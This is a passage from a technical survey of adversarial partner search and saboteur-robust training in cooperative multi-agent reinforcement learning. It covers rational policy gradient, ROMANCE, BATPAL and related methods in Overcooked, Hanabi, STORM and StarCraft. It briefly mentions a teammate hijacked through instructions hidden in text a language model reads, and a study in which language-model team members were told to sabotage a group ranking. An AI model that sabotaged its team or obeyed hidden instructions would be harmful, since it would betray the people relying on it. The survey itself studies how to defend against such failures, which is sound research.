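The less an adversary controls, the easier its findings are to believe. If an agent fails with one of Villin and colleagues' listed partners, anyone can watch that partner play with others and check that it behaves sensibly. A failure with one of GOAT's decoded partners needs more checking, and a failure with a partner that ROTATE trained from scratch needs the most. When the search finds no failures, ROTATE gives the strongest evidence that the agent is robust and a fixed list gives the weakest, because an agent that does well with ten listed partners may still fail with one that isn't on the list.

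The difference can be large, as in Hanabi. If Cui and colleagues had only been able to choose how often the off-belief learning agent played with each of their other three starting agents, the lowest score they reported for it would have been about 12. ADVERSITY, which could train new policies, found a partner with which that agent scored under 2.

That partner is also the hardest to defend as realistic, because it scored badly with every agent other than itself. A generator trained on recorded human games would probably never produce it, but the generator would also leave out reasonable players whose conventions are missing from the recordings.

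## Requiring the partner to be rational: rational policy gradient

Limiting a partner search to a fixed list or a frozen model keeps it believable by excluding most possible partners. Lauffer and colleagues (NeurIPS machine-learning conference, 2025) instead let the search train any policy, but require the resulting partner to be rational, meaning that its play is the best possible play with some teammate. This condition is meant to exclude a cook who stands in front of the plates all game, but allow one with an unfamiliar, efficient routine.

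### A move that is worse with everyone

ADVERSITY and CoMeDi prevent sabotage by making it hard for a policy to tell, during training, whether its partner is a stranger. Lauffer and colleagues use a game with a single move to argue that this isn't enough. Player X chooses row A or B, player Y chooses column C, D or E, and both receive the number in that cell:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
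| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

There are two good teams, one that plays A and C and one that plays B and E. Each team scores 1, but players from different teams score 0 together. Column D is strictly dominated, meaning that another column, C, scores higher whichever row the partner plays. With A, D scores 0.9 and C scores 1. With B, D scores −1 and C scores 0.

Adversarial diversity rewards it anyway. Suppose a program trains two teams for high self-play and low cross-play scores, with a weight of 0.25 on cross-play, the value that Lauffer and colleagues use in their own diversity experiments. Players from the two teams can pair up in two ways, so there are two cross-play scores:

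| Teams | Self-play scores | Cross-play scores | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, C) and (B, E) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| (A, D) and (B, E) | 0.9 and 1 | 0 and −1 | 1.9 + 0.25 = 2.15 |

The first team gives up 0.1 points in self-play by switching from C to D, but a stranger who plays B now loses a point, which adds 0.25 to the objective. Sabotage therefore raises the objective whenever the weight is above 0.1. A smaller weight would fix this example, but if D scored 0.99 with A, the weight would have to be below 0.01. In a version with four columns, both teams have a move like D, and the pair that sabotages gets 2.3, while the honest pair gets 2.

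Hiding the partner's identity can't help, because player Y plays D with everyone, including its own teammate. CoMeDi's mixed-play continues a game from a random point, so in a game with one move it only adds more self-play. This increases the penalty for playing D, but not always enough to prevent it. Suppose the first CoMeDi team plays B and E, and the weights are those from the Overcooked experiments, 0.5 on cross-play and 1 on mixed-play. A second team then gets 2 for playing A and C, and 2.05 for playing A and D.

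### A best response to somebody

If O(q) is what the search wants from a partner q, such as a low score for the tested agent, the constrained problem is to

maximise O(q), provided that q is a best response to some policy p′

p′ can be any policy, even one that doesn't resemble the tested agent. In the game above, C is a best response to A, and E is a best response to B. D isn't a best response to any policy, since C always gives a higher reward. Without D, the two teams with the highest objective values are the honest ones.

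Lauffer and colleagues use a second game to show what the condition does for a tested agent, which here chooses the row:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

This is the corridor game with an extra column, E, for a partner that causes a crash whatever the agent does. A search for the lowest score always picks E, which teaches the agent nothing. The rationality condition rules out E. If the agent plays A, the search now picks D, which is a best response to B, and the agent can improve by playing B more often. If the agent keeps learning while the search continues, the only equilibrium is for it to play A and B equally often. It then scores 0.5 on average with every rational partner, like the robot that tosses a coin.

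The condition requires an agent to do well with some partner, not necessarily with a copy of itself as GOAT requires, so it allows specialists. For example, the cook who only fetches dishes and serves could be close to a best response to one who keeps the pot full.

In another respect the condition is very strict. In a third game, row A scores 0.9, 0 and 1 with columns C, D and E, and row B scores 0, 0.9 and 1. Column E scores 1 with either row, so it is the only rational choice, and the constrained search leads both teams to play it. Unconstrained adversarial diversity finds the teams (A, C) and (B, D), which Lauffer and colleagues call artificially diverse. But a partner who always plays C is only a little unwise, not hostile, and an agent could easily meet one. In Overcooked, a cook who wastes a single step may not be an exact best response to any partner. Neural network training is never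 exact, so imperfect partners will turn up in practice, but the search objective doesn't favor well-meaning, clumsy ones.

The condition also doesn't make partners kind when the players have separate scores. In a game of chicken, standing firm is a best response to yielding. The search picks it with or without the condition, and the tested agent learns to yield. In purely competitive games, hurting the other player is already rational, so the condition changes nothing.

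### Training a partner through its practice games

No one can check directly whether a policy is a best response to something, because that would mean trying every possible p′. Rational policy gradient gets round this by training the partner as a best response from the start. The simplest version has three agents:

- The tested agent, whose policy stays fixed.
- The base agent, which is the partner that the search will produce. It plays practice games with a manipulator, and its reward is the score in those games.
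- The manipulator, whose reward is the search's objective. If the search wants a low score for the tested agent, the manipulator gets a higher reward the worse the tested agent does with the base agent.

The manipulator never plays with the tested agent. It can influence the result only through the practice games, where its play determines what the base agent learns. When training ends, the program discards the manipulator and keeps the base agent.

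In the second game, suppose the tested agent always plays A, and the manipulator plays A with probability m and B otherwise. The base agent then earns m on average for C, 1 − m for D and −1 for E. The manipulator would gain most if the base agent played E, but no value of m makes E worth choosing. It therefore does best by always playing B, so that the base agent learns D.

Each round of training has five steps:

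1. The program makes a copy of the base agent.
2. The copy plays practice games with the manipulator and takes a learning step towards a higher score. It may repeat this several times, which Lauffer and colleagues call lookahead.
3. The copy plays with the tested agent, and the program records the score.
4. The program adjusts the manipulator so that the copy's learning would have led to a lower score in step 3.
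5. The real base agent takes one learning step with the manipulator.

Step 4 is the unusual one. Let θ be the base agent's network weights and φ the manipulator's. With one step of lookahead, the copy ends up with the weights

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ U(θ, φ)

where U is the score in the practice games and α is the size of the learning step. The manipulator's weights appear in this formula, so θ′ depends on them. The program can therefore calculate how a small change in φ would change θ′, and how that would change the objective:

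φ ← φ + α₂ ∇_φ O(θ′)

In the example, lowering m a little makes D score higher in practice and C lower. The copy then shifts towards D, and the tested agent's score falls. Jakob Foerster and colleagues developed this way of learning through another agent's learning, now known as opponent shaping, in 2017. Lauffer and colleagues believe they are the first to use it for adversarial training.

With neural networks, the program has to estimate these gradients from a sample of games. The usual formulas for reinforcement learning don't account for how the manipulator's moves affected the base agent's update, so the method uses an estimator that does. The estimates are noisy, so training needs large batches of games to stay stable. The manipulator often has to learn much faster than the base agent to have any influence. In the coin-collecting game STORM, its learning rate was 80 times as high.

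Looking several steps ahead helps when the tested agent is learning too. In the second game, the adversary and the tested agent can keep switching between the two conventions in response to each other and never settle. Lauffer and colleagues found that with enough lookahead, the agent converged to playing A and B equally often. In rock-paper-scissors, the same cycling stopped only with more than about eight steps of lookahead.

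#### Partner-play

A base agent that practises only with its manipulator may never see the positions that come up with the tested agent. The manipulator could then get a low score simply by keeping the base agent's experience narrow, as with the robot that had never met a giver who started late. To prevent this, the base agent also plays some games with the tested agent, and its score there counts towards its reward with a small weight ε:

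(1 − ε) · (score with the manipulator) + ε · (score with the tested agent)

Lauffer and colleagues call this partner-play. They used a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi, 0.15 in STORM and 0 in the matrix games. The weight can't be too large, because it gives the base agent an incentive to cooperate with the agent it is supposed to expose. In the second game, with a manipulator that always plays B and a tested agent that always plays A, the base agent earns 1 − ε for D and ε for C. If the weight ε were above a half, the base agent would choose C and the search would fail. With neural networks the limit is lower. In their experiments with populations, weights between 0.05 and 0.1 produced more varied conventions, and weights between 0.1 and 0.2 produced more adaptable agents.

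#### Five uses of the same idea

The manipulator's reward can be any adversarial objective, so Lauffer and colleagues converted several existing methods to use rational policy gradient, abbreviated RPG in the methods' names.

| Variant | Manipulator's reward | Tested agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-RPG | Low score for the tested agent | Fixed | Find a weakness |
| PAIRED-A-RPG | High regret for the tested agent | Fixed | Find a weakness |
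| AT-RPG | Low score for the tested agent | Learns | Train a robust agent |
| PAIRED-RPG | High regret for the tested agent | Learns | Train a robust agent |
| AD-RPG | High self-play and low cross-play scores in a population | None | Find varied conventions, or train robust agents |

The regret versions add an antagonist, as PAIRED does for mazes, and use its score with the base agent in place of the best response's score. In AD-RPG, every member of the population is a base agent with its own manipulator, and all of them train simultaneously.

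### Going round the other way

Lauffer and colleagues tried AP-RPG on a self-play agent in Cramped Room, a small kitchen with a single pot. Paired with a copy of itself, the agent scored 240 points, or 12 soups, per game. An adversary with no rationality condition learned to stand in front of the plate dispenser. This brought the score to 0, but we can't infer anything about the agent from that.

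The constrained adversary learned to circulate counterclockwise, while the self-play agent had learned to circulate clockwise and relied on its partner doing the same. The two cooks met head-on, each waiting for the other to get out of the way, and the score fell to 4.6, less than one soup every four games. Counterclockwise is as good a direction as clockwise, so this is a real conflict of conventions that a person could easily cause by accident. The paper doesn't give the adversary's score with its manipulator, so the evidence that it is a competent cook comes from the training method and a video.

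An earlier version of the paper by Lauffer and colleagues reports that the search found a weakness in only two of five runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1. The published version gives only the 4.6. The project page gives a score of zero, which may be rounded or may come from the game in the video.

#### Blocking the plates

The researchers also compared populations of two teams in the same kitchen:

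| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

In the videos, adversarial diversity and CoMeDi agents in cross-play stand in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner can't finish a soup. The gap between the columns therefore doesn't show that these methods found incompatible conventions. Mixed-play was supposed to prevent this blocking, but the paper doesn't list the mixed-play weight it used for CoMeDi, so it is unclear whether a higher one would have helped.

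Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room contains very little genuine diversity, and that agents score badly together there only if they have an incentive to sabotage. *OvercookedV2* (2025) partly supports this, since its self-play agents from separate training runs scored almost the same with each other as with themselves. But the counterclockwise cook contradicts the conclusion, because it had no incentive to sabotage in its practice games and still brought a self-play agent's score down to 4.6.

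AD-RPG should have found this conflict too. Two teams that score 240 with themselves and with each other get 480 − 0.25 × 480 = 360 on its objective, while a clockwise team and a counterclockwise team with a cross-play score of 4.6 would get about 478. Either the search missed the better solution, or partner-play taught the teams to make way for each other. The second explanation is plausible because the two teams practise together. That also makes their cross-play score of 240 less surprising, since it shows that they can cooperate after some joint practice and is weaker evidence of how many conventions the kitchen has.

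These results affect how we should read other studies, such as *Efficient Generation Of Diverse Cooperative Agents With World Models*, where the XPM-WM teams in Cramped Room served 10.23 soups with themselves and 0.43 with each other. The two directions of movement show that conventions in this kitchen can clash, but blocking may also explain some of the gap. The CoMeDi teams in that study served 1.58 soups with each other, about 32 points, so they probably blocked each other less than the teams in the experiment by Lauffer and colleagues, which scored 2 points.

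### Collecting coins in STORM

In STORM, two players move around a grid, picking up green and red coins. Each sees only a small area in front of them. When they are close, they can interact, and the game draws one coin at random from each player's collection. If the colours match, both get a point. Green and red are equally good, so the choice of colour is a convention.

Lauffer and colleagues trained two teams with AD-RPG. After about 10,000 episodes, the manipulators had led one team to collect green coins and the other red. Cross-play scores fell but didn't reach zero. When players from different teams met, they first picked up coins of different colours, then noticed the mismatch and each picked up one that matched their partner's. If each player then holds one coin of each colour, they match half the time.

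CoMeDi's cross-play score dropped to zero in the same game, although its agents could have recovered in the same way. To make the sabotage easier to see, the researchers added a penalty of 0.1 points per step for any player standing in the top left corner. CoMeDi's agents learned to go there in cross-play and collect large negative scores, while AD-RPG's agents avoided it in both self-play and cross-play. The only reason to enter that corner is to lower the score, so this is the clearest evidence in the paper that mixed-play can fail.

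#### Two attacks, two verdicts

For a test of the attacks, the researchers hid each player's position from the other, so that players couldn't easily react to what their partner was doing. They then trained agents in different ways, froze them and ran three searches against each one. The unconstrained search always found a partner that collected no coins, so every agent scored 0 with it. The two constrained searches gave these scores:

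| Tested agent | Score in training | AP-RPG, search for a low score | PAIRED-A-RPG, search for high regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| AT-RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| PAIRED without the condition | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The search for regret found a partner with which the self-play agent scores 0.16. The search for a low score could also have found this partner, since both searches looked for rational partners for the same frozen agent, but it didn't. Its results make the self-play agent look nearly perfect, and more robust than the agents that trained against an adversary. A high score after a search may therefore mean only that the search was weak, and the regret search could be missing partners too.

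The searches may have missed the worst partners for AT-RPG and PAIRED-RPG. Suppose the tested agent can't tell its partner's colour, and a share g of the coins it collects is green. It matches a partner that collects only green with probability g, and one that collects only red with probability 1 − g. At least one of these probabilities is no higher than a half, and both partners are rational. Scores of 0.72 and 0.84 would then mean that neither search had found the worst partner. However, an agent might infer its partner's colour from which coins have disappeared from the grid. The usual reading, that these two agents are robust, therefore depends on how much they can see.

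The plain PAIRED agent did better under attack than in training because its training partner had learned to sabotage. Agents trained with ordinary adversarial training or adversarial diversity never learned to play, so they scored 0 in training and in every attack.

The AD-RPG agent was almost as fragile as the self-play agent here, though the researchers recommended the method for robustness in Overcooked. In STORM its skill came from watching its partner and adapting, and this test removed much of the information it needed.

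### Robust agents in Overcooked and Hanabi

To compare robustness, Lauffer and colleagues trained five seeds each of AD-RPG, adversarial diversity and two versions of self-play, one with a small bonus for random moves and one with a larger bonus. They then paired every agent with every other for 1,000 games per pair.

Self-play agents with the larger bonus often settled on the same strategy, so they played well together in Cramped Room and Forced Coordination, but they often scored close to zero with agents from other methods. In Forced Coordination, even the two groups of self-play agents couldn't play with each other, while the AD-RPG agents did nearly perfectly with all partners when they were the cook who picks up the onions, because they could adapt to any way of passing them. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where several routines work, AD-RPG agents from separate runs also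 did much better together than the self-play agents did.

The test pool included only agents from these four methods and no people. It's also hard to tell how much of AD-RPG's success comes from the rationality condition, because each agent trains with its manipulator and, through partner-play, with the other members of its population. Training with several partners should by itself make an agent more adaptable than one trained only with itself.

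Hanabi was the weaker test, because the researchers used agents without memory and two reduced versions of the game, one with three colours and three ranks and the other with four of each. Self-play with a large bonus for random moves did surprisingly well in cross-play, unlike in the full game. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that policies without memory, or games with fewer cards, leave less room for specialised conventions. AD-RPG was "comparably or stronger" than the alternatives, but this is little evidence of how it would do in the full game, which has 50 cards and conventions built on the whole history of hints.

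### What the condition lets through

Lauffer and colleagues don't test their definition on partners that turn hostile after recognising a stranger. The five-round sabotage game that Wang and colleagues built for ROTATE is a good test case. Matching on H or T earns a point, while playing S loses a point and ends the game. The grim partner plays T until there is a mismatch, then plays S.

The grim partner is rational by this definition. It scores 5 out of 5 with a partner that always plays T, and no policy can do better, so it is a best response to that partner. Its behaviour after a mismatch doesn't matter here because the two never mismatch. With a tested agent that always plays H, the grim partner causes a lower score and a higher regret than the stubborn partner, which always plays T, so both kinds of search would still choose it from among the rational partners. The rationality condition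 therefore allows a partner to play T in the first round as a handshake, without losing points, and to sabotage the game if the handshake fails.

Even open sabotage can satisfy the definition. If a player chooses S in the first round, the score is −1 whatever the other player does, so every policy is a best response to this player, including playing S. In the Overcooked layout Forced Coordination, a cook who stands still keeps the score at 0, so any behaviour by the other cook is a best response. A cook who goes to the serving counter in Cramped Room and stays there has the same effect. Read literally, the definition admits the cook who blocks the plates, whom it was supposed to exclude. The problem does not appear in the matrix games because only the column player has a ruinous move.

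The algorithm is better protected against sabotage than the definition is. If a manipulator ruins every practice game, all the base agent's moves earn the same, so the base agent learns nothing, including how to sabotage. But the manipulator can still keep the base agent incompetent, and an incompetent partner also gives the tested agent a low score. This may be related to a problem mentioned in the earlier version by Lauffer and colleagues, in which badly chosen settings sometimes made the manipulator's play collapse and score very little.

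#### What partner-play changes

Partner-play removes most of the manipulator's incentive to ruin the practice games. If the manipulator ruins them all, the base agent's reward varies only with its score with the tested agent. The base agent then learns to cooperate with the tested agent, which is the opposite of what the manipulator is rewarded for. To make the base agent learn something else, the manipulator has to offer it a convention that earns it reward.

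Partner-play also penalizes the grim reaction. Games with an agent that plays H do reach the position after a mismatch, and choosing S there loses a point. Nothing offsets that loss, because the base agent's reward doesn't include the search's objective. So partner-play, which the researchers introduced mainly to deal with unfamiliar positions, is largely what keeps the base agent rational towards the tested agent. With a weight of 0.1 the pressure is weak, and a policy that trains for a limited time may still react badly in positions it rarely sees.

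This protection can also hide a weakness. After a mismatch, the base agent could switch to H and earn 4 points out of 5 with the tested agent. A search that ended there would report a loss of one point, although the same agent scores 0 with a stubborn partner. The manipulator could counteract this by sometimes opening with H and then switching to T, so that the base agent earns points in practice games by sticking with T after a mismatch. Whether training finds this strategy is an open question. The published settings include partner-play in every game except the matrix games, so the experiments don't show what effect the constraint has on its own.

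The definition would close both gaps if it required the partner to be a best response to a policy that makes every possible move with at least a tiny probability, which game theorists call a trembling hand. The grim partner would then lose points by sometimes punishing its own teammate's slips, and cooperating with a saboteur would always have some chance of succeeding.

### Cost and missing comparisons

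Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training converges to rational partners, and in the earlier version they call the method only an approximate solution to the constrained problem. The method is also slow. In their experiments, adversarial diversity took about twice as long as plain self-play because it trains twice as many agents, and AD-RPG took about three times as long as adversarial diversity, or roughly six times as long as self-play. Training time rises in proportion to the number of agents, and runs took up to 24 hours on one GPU. The researchers used a simple learning algorithm instead of the more common PPO because they feared that a standard safeguard in PPO would interfere with the gradients through the learning step.

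Most of the experiments in larger games use populations of two. A population of eight would need eight manipulators, and the objective would have to push apart many more pairs of teams. The paper cites ROTATE and GOAT as concurrent work but doesn't compare its method with either.

It also criticises ADVERSITY, without running it, on the grounds that ADVERSITY, like CoMeDi, can't stop a policy from choosing a dominated move. This is true of part of ADVERSITY's training. Take player Y in the first game, with a teammate that plays A and a repulser that plays B. With the weight of 0.25 that Cui and colleagues use at the first level, C is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and D is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 = 0.925, so D is worth more. But they lower the weight to 0 for the last three levels, where C is worth 1 and D only 0.9, so the finished policy would probably play C. ADVERSITY wasn't built for games of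 one simultaneous move, so this calculation doesn't settle how it would do elsewhere. In full Hanabi, its adversaries knowingly played unplayable cards about as rarely as an ordinary agent does, and no one has yet run rational policy gradient on the full game for comparison.

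## When a teammate may be hostile: robust training against saboteurs

ADVERSITY, ROTATE and rational policy gradient all include measures to keep saboteurs out of the partner search, which is reasonable if every partner means well. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) object that researchers on ad hoc teamwork assume partners mean well, although deployed agents may face hostile ones.

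*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) names three ways the assumption can fail. A teammate may malfunction, it may deviate from the plan on purpose, or someone may secretly take control of it, for example through instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. In all three cases the teammate keeps acting and appears to work normally. If any of this can happen, the cook who blocks the plates is a realistic test partner, and a search that excludes this cook misses some of the most damaging failures.

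In many two-player games, a saboteur can hold every agent to a score of 0, which is the usual objection to training against saboteurs. This is less often true in larger teams. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) let an attacker control one member of a team of ten in a StarCraft battle. The attacker cut the win rate of ordinary agents from 100% to 46%, while agents trained with attackers won 89% of their games.

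In some tasks a saboteur does little harm. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models had to agree on a ranking in a survival exercise. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result, the teams did hardly any worse. The researchers suspect that discussion diluted the bad ranking, just as it diluted the advice of the best-informed members. A team of two could not dilute a saboteur's input this way because it has no majority to outweigh the saboteur.

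### A different problem from meeting a stranger

With a well-meaning stranger, the difficulty is an unfamiliar convention. In the hostile case, the team has usually trained together and everyone knows the conventions, but one member may stop following them. In Kazari and Dán's threat model, an attacker controls one teammate for the whole game. The others don't know whether there is an attacker, which teammate it controls or what it wants. (Kazari and Dán call the compromised teammate the victim, a word that other researchers use for the tested agent.)

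The same move can call for opposite responses depending on whether the teammate is cooperative or hostile. If an unfamiliar cook starts using the agent's pot, the agent should share it if the cook means well, but move to another pot if the cook is a saboteur, before a wrong ingredient ruins the soup.

### The price of preparing for the worst

The traditional defence is max-min training, in which a team learns the policy with the highest score against the worst possible attacker. A simple example shows the cost. A team can either work closely together or play safe:

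| | No attacker | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Work together | 10 | 0 |
| Play safe | 6 | 4 |

Max-min training chooses to play safe, because the worst-case score is then 4 instead of 0, but the team loses 4 points in every ordinary game. If a saboteur appears with probability p, the average regret is 4p for working together and 4(1 − p) for playing safe, so working together is better on average when saboteurs appear in fewer than half of games.

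Trained agents also show this loss. EIR-MAPPO, the method from *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2024), has each agent estimate which teammates are allies, but it trains against a worst-case attacker. In Kazari and Dán's foraging game without an attacker, it scored 0.59, while the same kind of agent without this training scored 0.97. These scores are rescaled, apparently so that 0 is a reward of 0.40 and 1 is a reward of 0.74. If so, the actual rewards were about 0.60 and 0.73, a loss of 18%. In the other three games, the loss was 0.02 or less.

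### ROMANCE: attackers with a limited number of moves

One way to avoid excessive caution is to limit what the attacker can do. In *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let an attacker choose which teammate to control and when, but only for a fixed number of moves per game, between four and eight in their main tests. The controlled agent must make the move it rates worst.

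A team that trains against one attacker may learn to handle only that attacker, so their method, ROMANCE, evolves a collection of them:

1. The program picks attackers from the collection, favouring those that lower the team's score most.
2. The attackers play against the team and learn to do more damage. They get a bonus for attacking differently from one another and a penalty that discourages them from using up their moves too early.
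3. A new attacker joins the collection if it differs enough from the most similar one already there. Otherwise, the program keeps one of the two at random. When the collection is full, the oldest attacker drops out.
4. The team trains against the selected attackers, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers tested ROMANCE in six StarCraft scenarios. The table shows win rates in one of them, 2s3z, where teams of five had trained against eight forced moves per game:

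| Training | No attacker | 8 forced moves | 14 forced moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 92.8% | 26.7% | 2.8% |
| One attacker (RARL) | 96.4% | 56.1% | 18.6% |
| Several attackers, no bonus for variety (RAP) | 98.1% | 64.1% | 14.0% |
| ROMANCE | 97.9% | 81.6% | 41.5% |

The test attackers came from new runs of ROMANCE's own generator, which probably favoured ROMANCE. In this scenario, training with attackers also helped in games without them, perhaps because the disturbances made the team explore more. In the other five scenarios, RARL's team did worse than the ordinary team when there was no attacker. In a battle with three units, for example, RARL's team won 86.0% of games, compared with 97.9% for the ordinary team and 96.0% for ROMANCE's team.

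When an attacker drew one unit away from the group, the rest of the ROMANCE team had learned to retreat and wait for it to return, as a recorded game shows. The ordinary team kept attacking without the missing unit and took heavy losses.

ROMANCE's robustness didn't carry over to stronger attackers. Kazari and Dán tested ROMANCE's published agents against attackers that control one teammate throughout the game. In 2s3z, the agents won 97% of games without an attacker, but 5% to 7% against the three attackers that no method in the comparison had trained against. Kazari and Dán acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because ROMANCE was designed for limited attacks.

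In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found the same problem more generally in over 82,620 experiments with robots, traffic control and power grids. For instance, a team that copes well with small errors in everyone's actions may fail when one member's observations are wrong. Later, in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one program to choose which agent fails and when, and another to control the failed agent, either at random or as harmfully as possible.

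### BATPAL: attackers sorted by how much harm they do

BATPAL, Kazari and Dán's method, replaces the single worst case with a range of attackers. An attacker's type is its private goal, and there are infinitely many possible goals. Teammates can't observe a goal, but they can observe its effect on the score, so Kazari and Dán sort attackers by severity. They first train an ordinary cooperative team as a reference, then define

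severity = (V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min)

V_max is the reference team's score without an attacker, V_min is its score with the most harmful attacker, and V is its score with a given attacker. In 2s3z, V_max was 15.3 and V_min was 4, so an attacker that lowers the score to 9.65, halfway between the two, has a severity of 0.5. The researchers divided the severity scale into four equal levels and represented each with the attacker in it that most harms the team being trained.

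The objective is to minimise Bayesian regret:

average over attackers of [best possible score against the attacker − the team's score against it]

The average covers all combinations of compromised teammate and type, including the case without an attacker, weighted by how likely each one is. ROTATE instead minimises the largest regret. Under an average, doing better against a rare saboteur can't make up for playing badly in ordinary games. But someone has to choose the probabilities. Kazari and Dán treated all types as equally likely in training, which probably made attacks far more common than they are in practice.

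After training the reference team, the program repeats these steps:

1. It draws a type at random, either no attacker or an attacker of a certain severity in control of a certain teammate.
2. The attacker plays with the current team. In separate games, it also plays with the frozen reference team, which measures its severity.
3. A belief network learns to guess from each agent's history who is compromised and how severely. The program knows the right answer and corrects the guesses.
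4. The team learns to score higher, with these guesses as an extra input.
5. The attacker learns to lower the current team's score while staying within its severity level. Its objective includes a penalty that grows steeply as it approaches either limit, and if it strays outside, its next updates only push it back.

The attacker has to do a set amount of harm to a team that isn't expecting it, whereas rational policy gradient requires a partner to play well with at least one other agent.

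Kazari and Dán prove that sorting attackers into levels limits the damage from excessive caution. If a policy is the max-min choice for level k out of K, its regret against any attacker in that level is at most k/K of the range from V_min to V_max. With four levels, the bound for the mildest attackers is a quarter of the range, compared with the full range for a single level. The proof assumes that agents see the whole state of the game and that each level has its own policy, so it doesn't directly apply to the single policy that BATPAL trains.

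#### Results with unseen attackers

The experiments covered foraging with five agents, a navigation game called Spread with three, and StarCraft battles with teams of five (2s3z) and ten (MMM). The table shows averages over the three attackers that were new to every method. One only tried to lower the score, and the other two also tried to behave inconspicuously. StarCraft scores are win rates, and the others are rescaled rewards.

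| Game | No adversarial training | EIR-MAPPO | BATPAL | Defender that knows the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Spread | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| StarCraft, 5 agents | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft, 10 agents | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Without an attacker, BATPAL scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four games, at least as well as the ordinary team. Caution therefore doesn't have to lower a team's score if the team can play normally until something looks wrong.

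The last column shows the score of a team trained against that attacker, so the gap between its score and BATPAL's estimates BATPAL's regret. Kazari and Dán describe this regret as almost zero, which fits the larger StarCraft battle better than the smaller one. In the smaller battle, BATPAL scored 0.52 against one of the inconspicuous attackers, while the team trained against that attacker scored 0.83.

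In the smaller battle, BATPAL won 72% of games against the attacker that simply lowers the score, compared with 33% for a version without the belief network. A version that received the attacker's true severity level won only 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the level describes how much harm an attacker does but not how it behaves, which may matter more with an unfamiliar attacker.

Kazari and Dán didn't test BATPAL in Overcooked or Hanabi, or with well-meaning strangers. They argue that severe attacks are easier to notice because they depart further from what teammates expect. A stranger with a different convention would also depart from those expectations and might look like an attacker.

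### Limiting what a teammate can ruin

Another defence is to avoid depending too much on any one teammate. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define the power of one agent over another as the points that the second would lose if the first made the most harmful move available for a single step. Each agent then maximises

task score − λ · (power that others hold over it, added up over the game)

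In one example, an agent can earn 3 points with a move that its partner could make worthless, or 2 points with a move that the partner can't affect. The first move is worth 3 − 3λ and the second is worth 2, so the agent chooses the safer move when λ is above 1/3.

The penalty applies in every state, including those that arise only after a teammate has misbehaved. Otherwise, agents that had avoided a fragile assembly line would start one as soon as a teammate failed, because depending on one another would no longer incur a penalty.

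Li and Dennis tested the idea in a modified Overcooked kitchen. One cook has only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. They share a pot in the middle, and each also has a private pot further away. They can make the most soups, nine per game, if only one cook uses the shared pot, but the other cook can spoil a soup there by adding one wrong ingredient, which no one can remove. If both use their private pots, they make eight.

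With λ at 0.25, the better of the two training methods lowered the average task reward from 104.9 to 94.4, roughly the loss from delivering eight soups instead of nine. The power over one cook fell from 217 to 86, and over the other from 204 to 77. In a second version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. The same method lost about 10% of the task reward and reduced the power over each cook from more than 100,000 to less than 140.

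This protection requires little sacrifice here because each cook has another pot. In Forced Coordination, a cook can avoid depending on its partner only if it stops cooking. Li and Dennis's measure also covers only single harmful moves, and they leave longer deviations to future work.

### Useful scores when zero is always possible

When Kazari and Dán let attackers control three of the ten StarCraft agents, every team they tested lost all its games against the most damaging attacker, including a BATPAL team trained for three compromised members. They report no informed defender for this case, so we can't tell from the result whether the teams were weak or the task was impossible.

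Sun and Wang propose a measure called security regret, the highest worst-case score any policy can achieve minus the tested policy's worst-case score. In Forced Coordination, both terms are 0, so no agent is penalized. In Asymmetric Advantages, an agent that stops cooking when its partner does would have high security regret, because it could have made soup alone.

Sun and Wang prove that no one can reliably measure security regret by watching ordinary games. Suppose a team can choose between two plans that both normally score 1. A compromised teammate could ruin one of them but has never done so. Past games look the same whichever plan is vulnerable, so no learning method can always pick the safe one. To find out which plan is vulnerable, someone has to search for the attack or analyse the game.

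Tests can also limit how many moves the attacker can force, as ROMANCE's do. Its team's win rate on the StarCraft map 2s3z fell from 89.9% with six forced moves to 41.5% with 14. Measuring this gradual decline is more informative than a single test against an unlimited saboteur.

A further option is to stop the attack and measure recovery. Li, Mao and colleagues distinguish two scores:

- **Robustness** is the average score while a disturbance continues.
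- **Resilience** is the average score from the state that the disturbance leaves behind, once it has stopped.

In Overcooked, a partner could block the plates for the first 100 steps and then cook normally. The remaining 300 steps are enough to make several soups, so the score would depend on whether the tested agent gets back to work. Knott and colleagues measure something similar with tests that start from unusual kitchen states.

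A team can be robust without being resilient, and vice versa. For example, it may cope with constant small disturbances but fail from an unusual starting position, often because it rarely met such positions in training. Li, Mao and colleagues also found that better training settings alone raised robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average, so some of the reported differences between defences may come from tuning.

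## How the methods compare on common tests and with people

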